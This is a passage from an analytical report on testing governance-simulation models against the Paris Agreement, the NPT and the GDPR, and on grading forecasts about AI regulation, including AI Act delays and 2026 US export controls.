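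One problem is the lack of a good control group. Jia and colleagues suggest that American investors turned from European start-ups to assets outside the GDPR's reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Europe and America each have 100 deals, and ten then move from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 deals and America 110. Comparing the two regions would put Europe's loss at 20 deals, twice the actual number.

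Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. Their best evidence is the timing. Apps had been leaving Google's store at about 100,000 a quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, which a clean-up by Google alone would not explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements. That is well below a third, but the survey reached only developers still in business, and it counted developers rather than apps.

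They also estimated that consumers would lose about 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. This estimate comes from a demand model and leaves out any gains from better privacy, although the remaining apps did become less intrusive, partly continuing an older trend. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the literature and found mostly harm to firms, though some studies found no visible effect on the connections between internet networks or on how much content websites publish. Far fewer studies cover consumers, he notes, because benefits to them are hard to measure. The evidence so far favours the British forecast on costs, but it can't show that the costs outweighed the benefits. None of these studies tests the Commission's €2.3 billion figure.

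### Enforcement through a lead regulator

The Commission also predicted "better and more consistent enforcement", mainly through the one-stop shop, under which a company operating in several member states would answer to one national authority. The 2012 assessment also considered a single EU authority. Officials expected this to make enforcement even more consistent, but rejected it as very costly and perhaps beyond the EU's powers. Under the final law, the authority where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead, and the other authorities concerned can object to its draft decisions.

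A sceptic in 2012 could have used the same rule to predict the opposite, that companies would settle where they expected a lenient regulator and that this regulator would have far too many cases. The record up to September 2022, which Johnson summarises from a public list, contains some evidence for both predictions.

| Country | Number of fines | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 496 | Not among the top three |
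| Italy | 181 | Not among the top three |
| Germany | 115 | Not among the top three |
| Luxembourg | Not among the top three | €746 million |
| Ireland | Not among the top three | €649 million |
| France | Not among the top three | €272 million |
| All countries | 1,279 | About €2 billion |

Enforcement was uneven across countries. Spain issued more than seven times as many fines per resident as Germany. Most fines in the list were for €10,000 or less, but a few very large ones raised the average to €1.6 million. Ireland and Luxembourg, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, account for about 70 percent of the total value. Almost all of Luxembourg's share comes from one fine on Amazon. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for processing Europeans' data in the United States. A simulation that predicted timid lead regulators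 would therefore pass if the codebook measured enforcement by the number of fines, but fail if it used their total value.

The timing of enforcement supports the sceptic more clearly. In 2020, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the people, money or technology to do their work. Johnson and colleagues note that regulators repeatedly criticised the web-tracking industry but did not fine it until December 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. France imposed the first fines, on Google and Amazon, although it was not the lead regulator for either company. French officials avoided the one-stop shop by using a national law based on the ePrivacy Directive. The Commission's 2017 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation would have brought those rules into the GDPR's enforcement system, so the regulation's failure helped to keep this option available to France.

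Fines are also an incomplete measure of enforcement. The list includes only fines that became public, and authorities often give warnings or demand changes instead, usually without publishing them. The possibility of a fine can also matter even when nobody imposes one. The maximum is 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so a site that earns 5 percent of its revenue in the EU could lose 80 percent of a year's EU revenue, while one that earns 80 percent there could lose only 5 percent of it. If fear of fines drives behaviour, sites with a small share of EU users should react most, and Johnson and colleagues found that these sites did cut more vendors than sites with a large share. For a simulation of how firms respond to regulation, this pattern is a better test than the total of fines, because it checks whether the simulated firms respond to the risk of a fine as real ones do.

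In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that normally gives authorities 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, plus up to 12 more if the case is complex. Lawmakers probably would not have added deadlines if the one-stop shop had worked as the Commission expected. The new rules apply from April 2027, so an analyst can set up a forward test by recording now how long she expects cross-border cases to take in 2028, with the recent average as her baseline.

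### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In a *de facto* effect, companies follow EU rules in countries that do not require it. In a *de jure* effect, other governments adopt laws influenced by EU law.

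The first depends on a calculation that a simulation can represent quite easily. Suppose a company would pay €10 million a year to run separate European and foreign versions of a service. It will run one version if following EU rules everywhere costs it €6 million in lost advertising abroad, and two if the loss is €15 million.

Some companies have applied GDPR standards outside Europe, while others have limited them to European users. Microsoft requires all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, which puts pressure on Australian software firms that have no customers in Europe. But when WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in January 2021, some of the most criticised changes applied only to users outside Europe. A foreign firm's compliance doesn't always show that the GDPR has influence beyond its legal reach. A Canadian shop that ships goods to France has to obey the GDPR for its French customers,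 so it is evidence of that influence only if it applies the same standards to its Canadian customers.

This kind of spread also distorts estimates of the law's effect in Europe. If European websites cut tracking by 15 percent, and American ones cut it by 10 percent because companies prefer a single system, comparing the two would show an effect of only 5 percentage points. The comparison would miss most of the law's effect, whereas the shift of investors across the Atlantic would make the effect look larger than it is.

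By 2021, 145 countries had general privacy laws. This figure is usually cited as evidence that governments copied the EU, but it is weak evidence on its own because many countries might have responded independently to the same new technology. A 2012 study cited by Siegmann and Anderljung tested for copying more directly. It listed ten features that appeared in the EU's 1995 directive but not in two older international texts, and looked for them in 33 privacy laws from outside Europe. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of the ten features, and thirteen had at least nine, which would be odd if countries had developed their laws independently.

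But that study dates from six years before the GDPR began to apply, so it shows the influence of the directive. The evidence for the GDPR itself is more recent and less systematic. In 2019 and 2020, 13 countries passed their first privacy laws and 13 others updated theirs, nearly all under the GDPR's influence. California and Virginia adopted laws that resemble it in part. China's 2021 law gives people similar protection against companies but not against the state, so a coder has to decide whether to count a partial copy. Some scholars would give much of the credit to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. All 126 privacy laws in one count share ten core elements of the Council's 1981 convention.

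The EU also rewards countries for copying the GDPR by letting companies send personal data freely from the EU to any country whose data protection the Commission considers adequate. The Commission had approved 14 jurisdictions by 2022. A model in which governments copy the GDPR because they admire it would fit the same record as a model in which they copy it to make trade easier, but only the second predicts that copying will weaken where there is no such reward.

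### Predicting the influence of the AI Act

That difference matters for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which offers no comparable reward. In August 2022, while the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung used the GDPR and two older EU product laws to forecast its influence. They expected parts of the Act to produce both forms of the Brussels effect. They thought companies would be most likely to apply the rules worldwide for some "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software that manages workers, and less likely to do so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, or for the Act's bans. They expected governments that trade heavily with the EU to be the most likely to copy the law, and China to be more likely to copy it than the US federal government.

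They did not simply assume that the AI Act would repeat the GDPR's history. They gave several reasons why the comparison might mislead:

- Data handling comes early in the making of a product, so running two systems is expensive, whereas a company can add a label to a chatbot for European users alone.
- Much of the cost of complying with privacy law is fixed, so extending compliance to more countries adds little.
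- The GDPR reaches far outside the EU and rewards countries that imitate it.

All of these favour a stronger effect for the GDPR than for the AI Act. An analyst who used the GDPR's spread as a base rate would therefore probably overestimate the AI Act's.

The forecast is careful but hard to score. It describes the effects as "likely" for "parts" of the law, with no date or probability, so one worldwide compliance programme and one foreign statute might be enough to confirm it. It also included the possibility that lawmakers would add rules for general-purpose models, which they did.

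Since then the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, the part of the Act on which the forecast mainly depends. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that technical standards and guidelines had to be ready first and that the EU was not backing down. The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when those standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules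 in surprise deal* reported. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

The prediction about companies therefore hasn't been tested yet, because nobody can observe firms extending the high-risk rules to other countries until the rules bind them in Europe. But one of its premises looks weaker. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels effect partly because they thought the EU could write workable rules early, and the missing standards suggest that they overrated this ability. The delay also gives other governments more time to write their own rules first. South Korea's AI law, for example, took effect in January 2026. Another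 reason for doubt, from Lancieri (2025) in *AI regulation*, is that governments increasingly use such rules to promote their own industries, which works against common standards.

Critics disagree about whether the delay will achieve anything. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. If so, another postponement in 2027 would not be surprising, and an analyst can estimate its probability now.

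The Omnibus would also amend the GDPR and the cookie rules, including matters that the failed ePrivacy Regulation was supposed to cover. This half is moving more slowly. Mondaq found no official timetable for it in spring 2026 and expected the next stages in 2027 or later. If it passes, countries that copied the GDPR may end up with stricter rules than the EU. A coder will then need to decide whether a government that keeps the old version is still following the EU.

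Supporters of the Digital Omnibus promise that the whole package will save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The 2012 assessment included a plan for monitoring and evaluation, and the new promise needs one too. The Commission could survey the same firms about their administrative costs before the changes apply and again in 2029, including some firms that the changes do not affect.

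## What success on past regimes says about AI governance

Suppose the analyst's simulation matches the record on the Paris Agreement, the NPT and the GDPR, and her colleagues find no leakage or careless scoring. They should now trust it more than before, and they can use Bayes' rule to work out how much more. They multiply their prior odds that the model is sound by how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is sound than if the rival explanation is true.

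The rival hypothesis is that the model only applies a crude rule, "governments adopt the regime and it then under-delivers". Suppose her colleagues start out 20 percent sure that the model is sound and 80 percent sure that it only applies the crude rule. Suppose also that a sound model matches each case with probability 0.9 and the crude rule with probability 0.7. If the cases are independent, the probability of three matches is 0.9³ = 0.729 for a sound model and 0.7³ = 0.343 for the crude rule, a ratio of about 2.1 to 1. Three matches therefore raise the odds that the model is sound from 0.25 to 0.53, and her colleagues' confidence in it from 20 to 35 percent.

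| Result of the back-test | Factor in favour of a sound model | Confidence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Three matches | 2.1 | 35% |
| Three matches on cases used to tune the model | About 1 | About 20% |
| Two matches and a miss | 0.55 | 12% |
| Fifteen matches | 43 | 92% |
| One correct prediction that talks would fail | 9 | 69% |

The matches in the second row are almost no evidence because they calibrate the simulation rather than validate it. A single miss cancels out more than four matches. The last row assumes that the crude rule, which always predicts adoption, has only a 10 percent chance of matching a case like the Baruch Plan, so matching one such case is stronger evidence than matching all three famous successes.

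Her colleagues mostly want to know whether the forecast about AI is right, and the back-test raises that probability even less. Suppose a sound model has an even chance of carrying over to AI. If the model is sound and carries over, its forecast is right with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.6. Before the back-test, the forecast had a 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63 percent chance of being right. After three matches, the chance is about 65 percent.

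### The transfer assumption

That even chance stands for the assumption that the causes of the old outcomes also operate in the new case, with about the same strength. Every back-test depends on this assumption but can't check it.

The analyst's own model of regulatory delay fitted the three regimes closely, with an average delay of 26 years, but it was badly wrong about AI. If the delay starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the model predicts the first binding rules for AI in 2048. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If the delay starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the prediction is still 14 years too late.

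Several causes are plausibly stronger or weaker now, including who holds the technology. In 1968 governments owned every nuclear weapon, so a model of the NPT has no private actor that could withhold the technology. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, that private companies control the leading AI models and most of the data on how they fail. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, to about 40 organisations. A simulation that included only governments would leave out that decision. The GDPR is the better guide here because it regulates firms, though it regulates what they do with data, not whether they may release a product.

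Speed is another difference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months over 13 years. At that rate, it would have grown about 64-fold in the three years between the first American draft of the NPT and the signing. The amount of uranium in a bomb hardly changed in that time, so negotiators could base a treaty on it. The EU's AI Act uses a fixed amount of training compute as the threshold for extra duties. That threshold can go out of date as training runs grow, but also if models improve without larger runs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run since February 2025. Models still improved a great deal over that period.

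Verification is also at an earlier stage than it was for nuclear material in the 1960s, when the IAEA already had inspectors. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that those a treaty most needs, such as chips that reliably count their own calculations, are the least developed. These would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Software can recognise AI training in a cooperative data centre with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training.

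Finally, AI may change the negotiations. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies which rely on the same few models could make the same mistakes at the same time. Two delegations in Geneva in 1965 could both misjudge Moscow, but they had separate advisers. AI might also help inspectors by reading more records than any human team could. No delegation to Paris, Geneva or Brussels had AI, so the old cases provide no evidence about the size of either effect.

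### Why the politics may carry over anyway

A defender of back-testing can reply that none of this changes what governments want from one another. A country that keeps building while others hold back gains from their restraint, whether the treaty covers coal or chips. In the deadlock Wilkinson and colleagues describe, which would have been familiar in 1946, the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its models. Earlier tests give this reply some support. The average of the parties' positions predicted EU laws on many unrelated subjects, and students playing roles did well at predicting the outcomes of disputes as different as those over nurses' pay and the Euphrates.

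Wilkinson and colleagues also expect governments to act on AI after a disaster, as they have in other fields. The Chernobyl accident led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry attacks of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, several governments strengthened their cyber authorities. Geddes's objection applies here, because the paper covers mainly crises that governments answered, although it does include the disjointed response to covid-19. The WannaCry example is also weaker than the other two, since stronger national agencies are not an international regime.

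The paper's more useful finding is that crises produced durable rules where institutions, experts and monitoring already existed. AI has few of these, and its international bodies cannot enforce anything. Crises may well have the same kind of effect on AI governance, but a weaker one, which would be enough to make a numerical forecast wrong.

### What each regime would have predicted for 2026

Three events from this year can serve as test items. The first took place in the United States. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not licensing. On 12 June, the government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at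 the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

The second is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, which six countries and ten companies signed. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The third came on 23 November, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

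The table sets out what a forecaster who relied on a single analogue might have expected. Another coder would fill in some cells differently.

| Event | Paris Agreement | NPT | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control of releases | Half right: access is voluntary, but an order took two models off the market | Half right: a leading power restricted foreigners' access, but without its main rival | Wrong: no legislature acted |
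| Paris Call | Half right: no penalties, but few states joined | Wrong: neither leading power signed | Wrong: it binds nobody |
| UN framework within a year (open) | A loose agreement, some years late | A treaty only if Washington and Beijing already want the same text | Regional laws first, then imitation |

No analogue does well, and all three miss the same two things: companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments and outnumbered them, and the American government acted through export law, for which the closest precedent is probably its controls on encryption. Lawyers had foreseen the use of export law. A memorandum summarised in LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists the export regulations and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, among the existing powers that might be used to oversee leading models without new legislation. The government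 has since used the export regulations and threatened to use the Act. An analyst who considered only "new law" and "no new law" as outcomes could not have predicted the use of existing powers, however good her model of Congress.

The crude rule is doing fairly well on AI. The amendment postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties would have applied, according to DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) finds progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, but unfinished delivery on infrastructure, energy and exports. A simulation that predicts these outcomes correctly has so far shown no advantage over the rule. Schwab's three archetypes are again hard to test, because recent events seem to fit all of them. Washington's June directive looks adaptive, the European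 delay looks like inertia, and the short list of signers in Paris looks like bifurcation.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters have also made predictions about AI policy, and the dates for some of these have passed. The best known are in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The team that wrote it has graded it twice, mainly on technology. Early in 2026 the team put progress on the quantitative items at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the figure for pace to between 70 and 90 percent.

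That update also graded a political prediction, which failed. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party has consolidated the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring chips by mid-2026. The update reported no sign of this. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a betting market that uses play money, traders at one point gave the nationalisation of Chinese AI research a 9 percent chance. The forecasters have since made their forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This is reasonable for forecasting technology, but it leaves out how governments respond, which a governance simulation is supposed to predict.

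The American parts of the scenario look more accurate. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had contributed to the original timelines, compares the scenario with events one year on. In the scenario, the Defense Department begins contracting directly with the leading AI company in early 2026, and Anthropic actually signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The scenario also includes a threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon did make such a threat.

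Other matches are looser. In May 2027 of the story, the leading company sidelines some employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge then blocked. In that case a government was punishing a company, so someone using a codebook written in 2025 would probably have scored the prediction as a miss. FutureSearch concedes that a story is hard to evaluate for accuracy.

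*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and finds that those about security and governance tend to come true early, while those about capabilities run late. The scenario's success rate depends heavily on how the predictions are counted. The tracker's headline figure is 27 of 53, which includes predictions that are confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 14 (26 percent) are confirmed. Four are behind, and the other 22 are either "emerging" or not yet testable. Leaving those 22 out raises the rate to 27 of 31, or 87 percent.

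The scenario's format causes much of the difficulty. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his coauthors filled in many details that they thought were each unlikely. For instance, they gave the AI systems' particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. If a story contains five such details at 20 percent each, its authors expect to get one right. A reader who sees one hit and four misses cannot tell that the authors were well calibrated unless they published their probabilities.

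### Other graded forecasts

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them the next. By July 2026, counting a partial hit as half, it had scored 67 percent on six policy predictions and 38 percent on four geopolitics predictions, compared with 75 percent on industry. Adding the four policy and geopolitics predictions from the latest round, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives 64 percent on policy and 43 percent on geopolitics. Of the 14 predictions in these two categories, five were hits, five were partial hits and four were misses.

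Bad timing accounts for many of the report's misses. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, three years before chips became central to American export controls. One of its policy hits was the prediction that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, but always predicting "no change" would have produced the same forecast. The report grades its own predictions and gives no probabilities, so there is no Brier score to compare with a baseline.

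Forecasting platforms do supply probabilities. Three of their questions about American AI laws have closed:

- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked about a law regulating AI before 2026. The final crowd forecast was 1 percent.
- Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) asked about a state safety bill, and 118 forecasters ended at 1 percent.
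- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) asked whether Congress would ban state AI rules for ten years.

The answer each time was no, so someone who always predicts "no new law" would have scored perfectly. The final forecasts look just as good, but they were easy to make because the governor had already vetoed the California bill when that question closed. Forecasts made while the decision was still open are more informative. At that stage, traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a veto 77 percent, which left 23 percent for the bill becoming law and earns a Brier score of 0.05. The governor vetoes only about 15 percent of the bills that reach him, so a forecast based on that rate would have given the bill an 85 percent chance and scored 0.72. The traders knew something about this bill that the base rate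 doesn't reflect, but this is only one bill.

The most instructive case shows that even carefully written forecasting questions can miss major government action. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the government's export-control directive against Anthropic took two leading models off the market. The directive did not count because the company had already released the models. It would not have counted under the RAND question either, because that question's criteria exclude executive action.

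In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance* (2024), Javadi also forecast AI governance from earlier treaties, using the Council of Europe's treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined. Javadi thought it more plausible that the UN would adopt a broad, binding AI instrument without the United States, China and many European states than that it would adopt nothing binding. The digital compact that governments adopted that September was not binding, and two years later Guterres was still asking for a framework. The nuclear ban was a poor guide because a majority of states without the weapons wrote it over the objections of those that had them, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many states without leading AI models would rather have access to them. But Javadi's article opens by suggesting that UN efforts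 might produce no binding treaty, so its forecast could count as correct under lenient scoring.

### What a back-test can be used for

A back-test is most useful for rejecting models. The crisis model of the NPT, for example, fails on the Baruch Plan, so anyone who applies it to AI has to explain why AI should be different. When a model passes, anyone who wants to use the result still has to show that it transfers to AI.

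Testing a simulation against past regimes can also expose an assumption its designer had not noticed. The Paris models neglected elections, for example, and anyone modelling American AI policy can correct for that before making a forecast.

Test results can also be used to rank models, provided all the models are tested on the same cases and against the same baselines. The ranking is more useful the more closely those cases resemble the situation being forecast. A model that does best on EU laws has been shown to predict compromises between governments that mostly want a deal. An analyst studying talks between Washington and Beijing may have better reason to choose the model that best predicted failures.

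### A forward test to register today

The analyst can avoid leakage and hindsight altogether by recording predictions now, in December 2026. The table gives five questions about the period starting 1 January 2027. Where there is any record of earlier occasions, the baseline probability is (yes + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of those occasions and "yes" is the number on which the event happened. The formula keeps a short record from producing a probability of 0 or 1.

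| Question | Closes | Record so far | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Congress enact a law with binding duties for AI developers? | 31 December 2027 | None in 2023, 2024 or 2025 | 20% |
| Will a US order stop or suspend access to a leading AI model, before or after release? | 31 December 2027 | One year in four | 33% |
| Will the EU's high-risk rules miss their new starting date? | 2 December 2027 | One of three main deadlines slipped | 40% |
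| Will the United States or China sign the Paris Call? | 9 November 2027 | Neither has | No change, 0% |
| Will UN members adopt a framework on AI risks with independent oversight? | 23 November 2027 | No close precedent | Average of five experts |

She should borrow wording where it already exists. The RAND criteria define a binding duty and exclude laws that only fund research. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by Jan* counts a law that overrides only some kinds of state AI rules, but not one that overrides them only by implication. The second question in the table covers both sides of a release because of what happened in June. She should also add an "other route" option to each question about regulation and, before 2027 begins, have someone else write down what it covers.

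Then she freezes the model, publishes its probabilities with a date, and names an outside judge. If she wants to update the forecasts, she should set the dates in advance, perhaps six months before each question closes, so that nobody scores a forecast made after the outcome is reported.

Five questions are too few, because by the earlier arithmetic it takes about 15 matches to raise a colleague's confidence from 20 to 90 percent, and real questions about one government in one year are not independent. She can add smaller questions that resolve often, such as those about state bills, committee votes and court rulings. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), about whether a court will block California's law on frontier AI, is a good model for questions on court rulings because it specifies the law, the remedy and the date. Thirty or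 forty such questions would be comparable to the 68 predictions that Le and colleagues have stored for GPS-Bench.

She can also use the same list to test the transfer assumption directly. She could fit one version of her model to the climate cases, one to the nuclear cases and one to the European cases, register each version's probabilities, and see which version predicts AI governance best. If none beats the baselines, she has reason to doubt that any of these histories, as she modeled them, carries over to AI.

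The idea that a crisis will bring governments together is the hardest to test this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035, so a prediction about how governments will respond to a disaster of that size may remain untested for a decade. A researcher could instead list every AI incident in 2027 above a much lower threshold, such as one death or $10 million in losses, and predict for each whether a government will adopt a binding rule in response within twelve months.
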